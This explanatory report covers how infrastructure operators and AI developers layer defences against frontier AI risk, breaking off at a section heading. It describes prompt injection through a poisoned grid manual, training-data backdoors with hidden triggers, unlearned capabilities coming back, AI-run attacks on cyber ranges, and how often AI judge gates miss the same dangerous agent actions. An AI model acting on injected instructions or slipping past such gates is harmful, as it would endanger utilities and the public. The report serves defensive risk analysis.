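# Managing frontier AI risk in critical infrastructure at model, system and ecosystem level

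## The three levels of protection and why infrastructure needs them

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them, including agents, which are programs that let a model plan several steps and carry them out with software tools. Critical infrastructure consists of services whose disruption would seriously harm the public, such as energy, water, transport, communications, health care and finance. Both the organisations that run these services and the people who attack them have started to use frontier AI. Some protections against the resulting harm are built into the model, some are added around a particular deployment, and some work only when many organisations share them.

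The United States counts 16 critical infrastructure sectors, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of 226 sources by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, includes organisations as well as machinery in critical infrastructure. According to the review, the sectors all depend on one another in complicated ways, run a lot of old equipment and tolerate very little failure.

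In this report, a developer trains a frontier model and usually also offers it as a service. An operator runs an infrastructure service, whether or not it uses AI.

### Why a waterworks differs from an office

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that monitor or drive physical equipment, while office IT handles documents, email and accounts. A small waterworks shows the difference. (The plant and its figures are hypothetical.) It takes water from a river, filters it, adds chlorine and pumps it to a town. Programmable logic controllers, which are small, rugged industrial computers, read the sensors and set the valves and pumps. Two people in a control room watch the screens and step in when something looks wrong. The office computers that send out the bills are IT.

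When the billing server needs a security update, the IT staff install it on a Sunday night and restart the machine. If the update breaks something, the bills go out late. The controller on the chlorine line can't be updated this way. The town uses water at every hour, so the line has to keep running, and engineers can change the controller only during a planned shutdown, about once a year. The controller is 25 years old, and its manufacturer stopped issuing updates long ago. It accepts commands from any machine that can reach it on the network, because its designers assumed that no outsider ever would. Errors in the controller also have physical effects, since too little chlorine lets bacteria through and too much makes people ill.

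Thapa and colleagues describe the same constraints across the sectors they reviewed and add some that matter particularly for AI. Operators see only part of what their process is doing, can tolerate few false alarms, and often depend on vendor-controlled AI components that they cannot inspect. Research on AI security, however, tends to assume that researchers can inspect the models and repeat experiments offline. A safeguard that needs full access to the model, frequent retraining or aggressive automatic intervention may therefore work well in a laboratory but be unusable on the chlorine line.

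### The three kinds of risk

*Mitigating AI Risk*, the US Department of Homeland Security's guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators, distinguishes three kinds of risk: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures of AI systems without any attacker. These categories come from the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which compared risk assessments that the agencies responsible for each sector had completed in January 2024, Industrial Cyber reported. The department kept the three categories in a later voluntary framework of roles, which Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) describes.

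IBM's *Inside the DHS's AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure* defines an attack using AI as one in which AI helps to automate, improve, plan or scale up a physical attack or a cyberattack. Hogan Lovells' *Security snippets DHS issues AI security and safety guidelines for critical infrastructure* includes autonomous malware, social engineering and the compromise of suppliers among its examples. An attacker with no experience of industrial control might ask a model to write a convincing email to the waterworks' maintenance contractor and then to explain the controller's protocol. The waterworks could face this even if it owns no AI. Thapa and colleagues conclude that models lower the expertise an attacker needs, though the attacker still has to gain access to the target and understand the physical process. Their literature search ended in January 2026, so it is safer to treat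 that conclusion as a minimum estimate of what attackers can do now.

The second kind is possible only where there is an AI system to attack. IBM lists manipulation of the algorithm, evasion (shaping an input so that a detector misses it) and interruption of the service. Language models are also open to prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as a supplier's manual. A backdoor is harder to find. Thapa and colleagues describe how an attacker can plant one by adding malicious samples to the training data. The model then misbehaves only when a particular trigger appears, so tests that don't include the trigger won't reveal the backdoor.

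AI can also fail in ordinary use, which DHS classifies under design and implementation. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), signed by nine agencies from seven countries, is the most direct official treatment of AI in industrial plants. The risks it names include the drift of process models over time and the bypassing of safety processes. To illustrate drift, suppose the waterworks uses a model trained on ten years of river data to recommend chlorine doses. As the river slowly changes and the pumps wear, the recommendations get a little worse each month without setting off an alarm.

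Real incidents can combine all three kinds of risk, as when an attacker uses AI to poison a manual and a hurried operator trusts the resulting advice. Thapa and colleagues object that sorting threats by the direction of attack leaves out how a failure spreads. They instead use five mechanisms, which range from new attack capabilities to the capacity of organisations to respond. The objection seems fair, but the older division is still useful for showing an operator that refusing to buy AI removes the second and third kinds of risk from its own site but leaves the first.

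### Model, system and ecosystem

Model-level safeguards act on the training data, the weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it responds) or the trained behaviour. A developer can filter hazardous material out of the training data. It can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on chosen examples, to refuse to help with an attack.

The system level covers the safeguards around a model in one deployment. Some are part of the developer's service, such as a classifier that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Others are at the operator's site. The waterworks, for example, might let an AI assistant read sensor data but give it no path to the controllers. This is a simple case of what Thapa and colleagues call bounded deployment, in which an operator deliberately limits an AI system's authority, connections and the consequences it can have.

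Ecosystem-level measures need many organisations. One example is fixing a flaw in software that hundreds of plants run. Another is incident reporting. If one waterworks reports that its dosing model has drifted, others can check their own models before those drift as far.

Each level of protection misses some risks that another can reduce. If an attacker uses another company's model, or one whose weights anyone can download and alter, the refusals that the waterworks' supplier trained into its own model don't help, but repairing the software the attacker hopes to exploit does. If the dosing model drifts, a hard limit on the dose helps much more than sharing news about hackers. A developer can protect thousands of customers with one change to its model, but it knows nothing about this waterworks' chlorine line.

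Authors divide the levels differently, so the terms can be confusing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, uses four levels, including a separate one for data. Thapa and colleagues use "system-level" to mean the whole interconnected infrastructure, including its people and institutions. The DHS guidelines apply the term to all three kinds of risk. The table gives the equivalents used in the rest of this report.

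| Term and source | What it covers there | Term from here on |
|---|---|---|
| Data level, Ziosi and colleagues | Filtering and curating training data | Model level |
| Model level, Ziosi and colleagues | Fine-tuning, removal of harmful capabilities, resistance to attack | Model level |
| System level, Ziosi and colleagues | Monitoring, steering and guardrails around a model | System level, which also includes limits at the operator's site |
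| Ecosystem level, Ziosi and colleagues | Documentation, incident reporting, tools that help others defend themselves | Ecosystem level, which also includes repair of shared software |
| System-level risk, Thapa and colleagues | Risk across connected infrastructure and the organisations behind it | Risk across the infrastructure as a whole |

Ziosi and colleagues order their levels the way product-safety standards rank protections, by how well they tend to hold. A design that is safe in itself comes first, then guards and protective devices, then instructions, which the user may not follow. This ranking, which would make safeguards in the data and the model the strongest, is doubtful for frontier AI. Techniques that make a model "unlearn" a harmful capability suppress it in most situations, but the same review cites several studies in which determined users brought it back with clever prompts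 or further training. An operator should not assume that a protection is stronger because it is closer to the model.

The two 2026 papers also leave out different risks. Ziosi and colleagues exclude security, while Thapa and colleagues exclude safety failures that don't involve security. A waterworks has to deal with both hackers and model drift, so it needs both literatures.

### Where defence in depth comes from

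Defence in depth is the practice of arranging several different protections, or layers, so that harm requires all of them to fail. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea from the nuclear power industry, which has developed it most fully. It starts with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". In 1996 an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency set out five levels for reactors. The first prevents departures from normal operation, later ones prevent damage to the core, and the last limits an accident's effects on the surroundings. Other agencies count as few as two levels, prevention and mitigation. The number of levels matters less than their sequence, in which each level is designed for the case where the one before it has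 failed.

Ee and colleagues illustrate the rule with a near miss. On 23 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft made two more useless, leaving only a low-voltage switch to prevent detonation. Engineers call the loss of several layers to a single event a common-cause failure, and the risk of it is why they want layers that are independent of one another.

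AI shares the conditions that led the nuclear industry to adopt this approach: failure has serious consequences, the technology is complicated, and nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong. But Ee and colleagues advise against copying the nuclear version directly. Reactors come in a small number of well-understood designs, and their accidents tend to follow a known course. Engineers can estimate how often hardware will break, whereas software fails because of flaws in the overall design. Operators can also bring a reactor to a safe state by shutting it down. If a waterworks switches off its AI, the town still needs water, so someone on duty has to know how to run the plant by hand.

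Cybersecurity offers a closer parallel. The US Department of Defense wrote defence in depth into a directive in October 2002, as a combination of people, technology and operations. Others arranged the layers along an attacker's route, from the network perimeter to individual machines and then the data. Cloud computing, personal devices and remote work later made the perimeter hard to locate, and defenders began to add "zero trust", under which a system checks every request, including those from inside the network. The SolarWinds attack showed why that mattered. Attackers with links to Russia used the software company's own update process to get past standard defences and infect 18,000 companies, and AI models also reach operators through suppliers and updates.

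Unlike an earthquake, a hacker studies a reactor's defences and looks for gaps. Ee and colleagues see the main lesson of twenty years of cybersecurity as being that no single scheme for arranging layers of defence is enough when systems change and opponents are determined. They propose using three schemes side by side.

### Organising the layers by function, lifecycle or threat

The functional approach starts from the jobs that an organisation must do whatever the threat. Its best-developed form is the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has govern, map, measure and manage functions. A developer first checks its coverage against the full list of categories, then picks those that matter most for severe harm and applies several independent measures to each. For the category "identify possible misuse", two teams might do the work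 separately and a third might look for flaws in their results. Ee and colleagues recommend starting with this approach because its materials are the most complete and because good governance and access control help even against threats that nobody has foreseen.

A long list of functions is too general to show what to do first, or whether the measures would stop a particular attack. Cybersecurity has a NIST catalogue of more than 1,000 specific controls to fill in the detail. Frontier AI had nothing comparable when Ee and colleagues wrote in October 2023.

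A lifecycle approach instead organises safety work by the stages of a model's life. Ee and colleagues use six: planning, data collection, training, evaluation, staged deployment, and operation with monitoring. This approach pushes safety work towards the early stages, where faults are easier to fix, while making clear that the work continues after release. When they compared the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023 with the functional and lifecycle schemes, they found weaknesses in risk governance, pre-deployment reviews, and post-deployment monitoring and incident response.

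A lifecycle scheme tends to miss anything that belongs to no single stage, such as protection against a disloyal employee. It also focuses on the developer's own activities. Outside programmers were building autonomous agents on top of GPT-4 soon after its release, and a plan that covers only what the developer does can easily overlook such agents. The scheme suits an operator even less well, because the waterworks comes in at the fifth stage and had no say in the first four.

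The threat-based approach looks at security from the attacker's point of view. It is based on ATT&CK, a public database in which the non-profit organisation MITRE records what real attackers do. In 2023, the database was sorted into 14 tactics and more than 300 techniques. Defenders use it to look for gaps in their security or to stage mock attacks. In a 2020 survey of 325 medium-sized and large companies, 81% used it, though only 57% of respondents found it helpful for spotting gaps in their security tools. MITRE has a similar database for machine learning, ATLAS, which Ee and colleagues want to cover both techniques for attacking a model, such as getting round its refusals, and techniques for using a model against other targets.

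Those two headings correspond closely to attacks on AI and attacks that use AI. The third kind of risk fits under neither, because it involves no attacker and the list covers only attackers' techniques. An operator who planned only from such a list could be well prepared for a poisoned manual but have no safeguards against a dosing model that drifts.

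## Mapping the routes to harm and deciding what risk is acceptable

Over-chlorinated water is equally dangerous whether a hacker, a maliciously altered manual or a drifting dosing model caused it. An operator can therefore plan for all three by starting from the harm. It writes down the event it wants to prevent, asks what would have to happen immediately before, and repeats the question until it reaches causes outside its control. Each link in the resulting chain is a point where a layer of defence could prevent the harm.

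AI developers use a similar method to study cyberattacks. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the approach of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Threat modelling typically begins with the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on infrastructure. Developers identify these by studying past disasters and consulting experts. They then write scenarios that specify the attacker, the weakness, the stages of the attack and the likely damage, and state their assumptions about the attacker's skill and tools. Finally, they look for bottlenecks, the steps that stop most attackers and at which a model's help would matter most, and concentrate their safeguards there. An operator can use the same scenarios to look for the steps it controls.

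### A grid operator's assistant

Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in the electricity sector. A transmission company, which carries high-voltage power across a region, buys an AI assistant to sort incidents, plan maintenance and advise the control room. The assistant searches engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on how the grid is connected, vendor advisories and company procedures. An attacker alters one of these sources. During a difficult shift, the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks like normal procedure, and an engineer who is short of time and tired of alarms accepts it. The action strains neighbouring systems. Other tools have read the same altered source, so staff take longer to find the problem.

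The table traces this route backwards from a blackout. It includes both ordinary electrical safeguards and protections that Thapa and colleagues draw from the case, such as checks on where a document came from.

| Step, starting from the harm | Layers that could act | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| A local disturbance spreads and a region loses power | Automatic disconnection of some customers to save the rest; emergency plans agreed with neighbouring grids | The operator and its neighbours |
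| The switching action overloads nearby lines | Interlocks that refuse dangerous switching; a load calculation that doesn't use the assistant's data | The operator |
| The engineer accepts the recommendation | A second person's approval; a rule for when to stop and escalate; a practised fallback procedure | The operator |
| The assistant recommends the action | Training the model to resist instructions hidden in documents; limits on what the assistant may propose | The developer and the vendor |
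| The assistant reads the altered document | A check of the document's origin and version before it enters the library | The vendor and the operator |
| The attacker alters the document | Secure accounts at the publisher; a warning to everyone who uses the document | The publisher and the industry |

Layers near the top of the table protect against many causes. An interlock that blocks a dangerous action, for example, also works when an engineer makes the same mistake without any AI. Layers near the bottom address fewer causes, but they act earlier and can protect every other company that reads the same document.

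The operator should also record what each layer relies on. If the load calculation uses the same altered notes on grid connections as the assistant, a single change to that file corrupts both the assistant's advice and the check on it. This would be a common-cause failure, like the one that almost set off the bomb at Goldsboro.

### How one altered document becomes a blackout

Thapa and colleagues use their five mechanisms to explain why a change to one document in the grid case could become a problem for a whole region. Prompt injection, data poisoning and supply-chain compromise are accurate labels for parts of the case, but they don't explain why the effects could spread that far.

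Capability emergence covers the new abilities that AI gives to attackers and defenders. Attackers can use whatever works, while a grid operator must meet requirements on timing, false alarms, record-keeping and human approval before it uses AI in its defence. Infiltration pathways are ways into the data, the model or its suppliers before the AI is in use. They include "shadow AI", AI tools that staff use without approval, for example when an engineer pastes notes about the grid into a public chatbot.

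Cross-system propagation is the spread of a failure to other systems. If several operators use the same model, one compromise upstream can affect them all at once, and software can pass on a fault faster than people can investigate it. Control authority is about who makes the decisions in practice. The engineer in the example had the final say but lacked the time and information to use it well. Response capacity is the organisation's ability to notice, contain and recover from a failure. It is weaker if nobody knows whether the vendor or the operator should take the assistant offline.

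The five mechanisms come from a structured review of published work. Thapa and colleagues wrote one main question for each mechanism and divided it into ten narrower ones, which they call probes, making 50 in all. They screened 250 records, kept 226 and noted which probes each source helped to answer, then merged overlapping probes into 21 categories. Because they started with the five headings, the review can't show that five is the right number, and they warn that it may underrepresent risks outside the framework.

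The evidence is also uneven. Of the 226 sources, 157 concern capability, 65 infiltration, 40 control, 35 response and only 23 propagation (a source can count towards more than one category). These figures measure how much people have published, not how often something goes wrong. Thapa and colleagues attribute the low number for propagation to the difficulty of observing failures that AI spreads between sectors, and they claim only that such spread is plausible. Operators still have reason to consider this risk, because a failure that crosses several systems could do the most damage. They can at least list the other organisations and tools that depend on the same model or documents.

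### An outsider and a small waterworks

For the second route, suppose the waterworks from the previous section uses no AI. Someone with little knowledge of water treatment wants to harm the town and has a frontier model that can run software tools. The harm to prevent is water with a dangerous chlorine level reaching people's homes.

| Step, starting from the harm | Layers that could act | Who can act |
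|---|---|---|
| Unsafe water reaches homes | A storage tank that gives staff time to test the water; a warning to the public | The operator and health authorities |
| The plant doses the water wrongly | A physical limit on the dosing pump; a separate chlorine sensor that stops the flow | The operator |
| The attacker sends the controller a harmful command | A one-way link that lets readings out but no commands in; changes only from inside the plant | The operator |
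| The attacker moves from the office network to the plant | Separate networks; remote access that staff switch on only while a contractor needs it | The operator |
| The attacker takes over office computers | Protected administrator accounts; monitoring; quick isolation of infected machines | The operator or its IT contractor |
| The attacker finds a way in | Fewer systems on the internet; quick repair of software that many utilities use | The operator and software suppliers |
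| The attacker gets help from a model | Trained refusals; filters on requests; closure of suspicious accounts | The developer |

Attackers seldom need an unusual way in. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through four routes: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts and flaws in remote services. Some of these routes also exist at a small waterworks, which has email, accounts and probably a remote connection for contractors.

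An attack changes as it moves from office IT to the plant. Thapa and colleagues write that some office IT techniques may carry over to industrial protocols, but that the attacker also needs to know the particular site. Tests of AI's offensive ability cover the office part of the route much better than the plant part.

### What frontier models have done in tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

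A month later, a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Both tests used small networks without defenders. The model started with network access and faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm.

AISI then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way through. The newest results are in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. Both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours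 and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The network's machines had automatic protection, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. One important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked recent security updates. A configuration error also let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to block at the start, although the models still had no login details. The test therefore shows little about how well a model can break in from outside, which AISI plans to test separately.

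Other test conditions may have caused the results to understate the models' abilities. Bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could all have improved the results, and AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. The simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

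Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But according to Help Net Security, he also thinks the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", compromise some UK company networks on their own. That seems a fair reading, since the test produced consistent results but included no defenders.

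### From office networks to plant controls

Zero Energy simulates an office IT network, so its results don't directly measure a model's ability to attack operational technology (OT). AISI has a separate range for that, "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but AISI cautioned that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking OT, because it had got stuck in the IT sections. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in May.

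A model has therefore attacked a simulated industrial system from start to finish without human help, on a range with no active defenders. None of these results comes from a working plant with ageing controllers, staff in the control room and safety equipment that an attacker can't reach through the network. The waterworks can't use them to estimate how often an attack on its chlorine line would succeed.

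An attacker can also harm a utility without mastering its controllers, for example by locking the computers that staff need to run it. In November 2026 the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI-powered malware would be used in a ransomware attack on UK critical national infrastructure by 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The NCSC has also reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks of all kinds since September.

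On the water route, the operator should plan as if a cheap automated attacker could take over the office network once inside it. The layers of protection between the office and the plant, and those on the chlorine line, then matter more. The developer's safeguards still help while attackers depend on its service. But AISI estimates that models with downloadable weights lag the frontier by four to six months, and Haigh expects some with abilities like Astra's during 2027.

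### How safety engineers set a limit

No set of layers reduces the risk to zero, so the operator has to decide how much of the remaining risk, called residual risk, it can accept. Safety engineers usually express risk as a combination of the severity and likelihood of harm. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

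Process safety, the discipline that tries to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases at industrial plants, applies the same idea. A company decides how often it can tolerate accidents of each severity, and an accident that could kill people has to be much rarer than one that only ruins a pump.

Between the unacceptable and the broadly acceptable, the operator has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In British practice this means adding protections until the next one would cost grossly more, in money, time or trouble, than the reduction in risk is worth. Suppose that the waterworks applies the nuclear limits and puts the yearly risk of a death from wrong dosing at 1 in 100,000. An £8,000 device on the pump would reduce that to 1 in a million, so the waterworks should buy it, even though the risk was already below the upper limit. It needn't spend £30 million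 on a new plant to reduce the risk a little further. (All the waterworks' figures here are invented.)

A safety margin is the distance between the worst condition a design allows and the point where harm begins. Suppose people fall ill when chlorine reaches 10 units. The sensor may read 10% too low, and the level can rise by another unit while the pump stops. If the pump is set to stop automatically at a reading of 8, the true level could already be 8.9 and peak at 9.9, which leaves almost no margin. With the stop set at 6, the peak could reach about 7.7.

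The same thinking applies to estimates of what attackers can do. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier it had estimated eight months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded both trends. AISI warns that the curve isn't a forecast and that it has only six tasks of eight hours or more. But if task length kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow almost sixfold between one yearly shutdown of the waterworks and the next. A protection on the chlorine line that is only just adequate against today's models has too little margin to leave unchanged for a year.

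### Why developers use capability thresholds

Developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model ability at which a developer commits to further assessment or stronger safeguards. The table compares the two safety limits with three cyber thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum lists as of January 2026. Meta's threshold is based on an outcome, but it also describes something that AI can do.

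| Criterion | What it covers | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failures that prevent continued safe flight and landing | Failures per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear industry | Risk of death | Probability per plant-year |
| Microsoft, "High" | Meaningful help for a low- to medium-skilled attacker with highly disruptive attacks, including on critical infrastructure | None |
| Meta, "Cyber 1" | Automated compromise, from start to finish, of a corporate-scale network protected to best practice | None |
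| OpenAI, "High" | Automation of whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or of finding and exploiting operationally relevant vulnerabilities | None |

The Frontier Model Forum compares thresholds based on computing power, risk and capability. The amount of computing power used in training is the easiest to measure, but more computing power doesn't always mean more risk. A limit on risk itself would be the most direct, but developers find future risks too complicated and uncertain to estimate reliably. Capability is a better indicator of risk than computing power, and is easier to measure than risk itself. Some developers set several levels, so that safeguards come into force well before the risk becomes intolerable.

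The Forum represents the companies that these thresholds bind, so it has an interest in how they are set, but its argument about measurement is still serious. Engineers can use tests and records to estimate how often an aircraft part will fail, whereas an attacker chooses a target and changes tactics when something doesn't work.

Capability is also hard to judge, because the thresholds depend on words such as "significant" and "meaningful", and developers haven't agreed on what counts as best-practice security. For example, it is debatable whether Zero Energy, with one protection turned off and its updates out of date, was a well-protected network. The Forum advises developers to combine several kinds of evidence before deciding that a model has crossed a threshold, but it doesn't settle how test performance translates into risk.

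### What an operator can use instead

An operator's risk depends on a model's capabilities, but also on who wants to attack the operator, how they could get in, which layers of protection they would meet and how much harm could follow. When a developer announces that its new model has crossed a cyber threshold, a waterworks with a physical limit on its chlorine pump and no permanent remote connection faces a very different risk from one that has a permanent connection and no such limit. Ziosi and colleagues similarly criticise capability thresholds for often neglecting circumstances outside the model, which makes it harder to judge how strong the safeguards need to be.

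Knowing that a model is below the threshold gives the operator little reassurance either, because an attacker can use another company's model, and a dosing model can drift even if it has no cybersecurity ability.

Many developers also judge a new model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to a baseline such as a competitor's model or their own previous one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the total risk can rise unnoticed if the baseline keeps moving. Over ten releases, every developer could truthfully report a small increase, while the waterworks would face all ten increases combined.

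An operator can still write its own criterion. For failures without an attacker, such as drift or worn pumps, it can collect records and set a tolerable frequency for each severity, as process plants do. For deliberate attacks, a frequency would rest largely on guesses about people, so a design rule is more dependable. Ziosi and colleagues mention the safety goal that no single failure should cause loss of life. The waterworks could adapt this goal to require that no single stolen account, wrong recommendation or broken device can lead to unsafe water, even if the attacker already controls the office network. An engineer can check this rule by going through the table, without estimating the probability of an attack.

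The operator should record when it drew up its map of routes to harm and its criterion for acceptable risk, since both rest on assumptions about what attackers can do. Haigh advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. A new remote connection or AI supplier would be another reason for the waterworks to review the routes.

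## Estimating how much several layers protect together

The waterworks' design rule keeps any single failure from making the water unsafe, but it doesn't show how much protection a second or third layer adds. Process engineers estimate this with layer-of-protection analysis, which uses simple multiplication. The method also works for layers that involve AI, provided they don't fail for the same reasons.

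### Multiplying the layers

The analysis starts with an initiating event, the first thing to go wrong, and an estimate of how many times a year it happens. Each layer gets a failure probability, which is the chance that it doesn't work when the operator needs it. Multiplying them all together gives the expected frequency of harm:

harm per year = initiating events per year × P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ

The table applies this to the altered document in the grid company's library, using illustrative figures. The harm is an unsafe switching action that goes ahead. To be cautious, the calculation assumes that the assistant always passes on the error and the engineer on duty always accepts it.

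| Event or layer | Illustrative figure | Events per year that get this far |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker alters a document | 0.5 a year | 0.5 |
| The check of the document's origin misses the change | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| A second engineer approves the action | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| The load calculation misses the overload | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| The interlock fails to refuse the action | 0.05 | 0.00005 |

The result is one unsafe action in 20,000 years, even though each of the four layers fails between 5% and 20% of the time. Defence in depth is attractive because several mediocre layers can protect as well as one excellent layer that nobody knows how to build.

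Engineers count a layer only if it could prevent the harm by itself, if somebody can test it, and if it doesn't depend on the initiating event or on another layer in the table. The load calculation fails the last condition if it reads the same altered notes as the assistant. Its failure probability is then 1 instead of 0.1, and the estimate becomes once in 2,000 years.

A layer also gives no protection against a threat that never passes through it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) illustrates this with invented detection rates for an insurer's assistant protected by the model's own refusals, a filter on what the user types and a filter on the answer. Together, these layers let through 6% of malicious instructions typed by a user, but 42% of those hidden in a document the assistant retrieves, because these rarely pass through the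 first filter. None of the three stops the assistant from fetching a file that the user has no right to read, which only access control on the documents can prevent. The grid company therefore needs a separate calculation for each route to harm.

### When layers fail together

Dung and Mai calculate in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) that ten layers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If the layers always failed in the same cases, all ten would fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them would add no protection.

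Most real layers fall somewhere in between. Reliability engineers often describe them with the beta-factor model, which divides each layer's failures into two parts. A fraction, called beta, comes from causes that disable every layer at once. The rest are the layer's own. If each of n layers fails with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Suppose that each of three layers fails 10% of the time and that a tenth of those failures are shared by all three. Shared failures then occur 0.1 × 10% = 1% of the time. Each layer fails independently the other 9% of the time, so all three fail this way at once about 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.07% of the time. The total is about 1.07%, more than ten times the 0.1% for fully independent layers.

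| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

The fourth layer adds almost nothing, because the shared 1% remains however many layers there are. Halving the shared fraction would reduce the figure for three layers from 1.07% to 0.59%. Once an operator has two or three layers, finding out what they have in common may help more than adding another.

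The model is crude. It assumes that a shared cause disables every layer, when it might disable only two out of three, and somebody has to choose a value for beta. If test results exist for two layers facing the same inputs, the operator can use their correlation, ρ, instead. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for the chance that both fail:

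p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two layers each fail 10% of the time and their failures have a correlation of 0.3, both fail together 3.7% of the time, compared with 1% if the failures were independent. The second layer still stops 63% of the failures that get past the first, but independent layers would stop 90%.

### What measurements of AI safeguards show

The most useful measurements so far concern AI agents. An agent can do damage with a single command, such as deleting a database, so companies use gates to check each proposed action. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) compared a rule layer, which is a list of 174 text patterns and uses no AI, with four "judges", which are general chat models that read the action and decide whether to allow it. The gates should have blocked 560 of the 1,119 test actions.

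| Pair of gates | Dangerous actions missed by each | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rule layer and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

When one of the two judges missed a dangerous action, the other also missed it about half the time, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43, or a beta of about 0.46. The rule layer and the judge came very close to the figure expected for independent layers, even though the rule layer was the less accurate gate.

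Yang also converts each combination into the number of independent layers that would perform equally well. The two judges in the table performed like about 1.3 independent layers. All four together performed like 1.65, if an action that a judge refers to a human counts as a miss. Using judges from different companies made little difference. One from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek together performed like 1.26 layers, counted the same way.

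A gate's score on its own turned out to be a poor guide to how much it adds to the other layers. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own misses by 20%, but they caught nothing that any panel of three judges had let through. An operator who compares products by stand-alone accuracy could easily pay for an improvement like this, even if the other layers already catch the same cases.

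The evidence for combining rules with a judge is encouraging but not conclusive. Yang found no correlation between their misses, but couldn't establish that they were independent because both missed the same action so rarely. Most of the test actions came from the project that built the rule layer. On one set, which covered cloud services and other areas the rules weren't written for, the rule layer missed 53% of the dangerous actions. On another team's test set, the rules' and judges' misses were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Nobody in these tests was adapting to the rules or judges, so the results describe ordinary errors better than attacks.

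Alotaibi and Ahmed tested safeguards around chatbots against an adapting opponent. They found that multiplying the failure rates of the individual layers underestimated the failure rate of the whole stack in every comparison precise enough to show a difference.

### Why different models make the same mistakes

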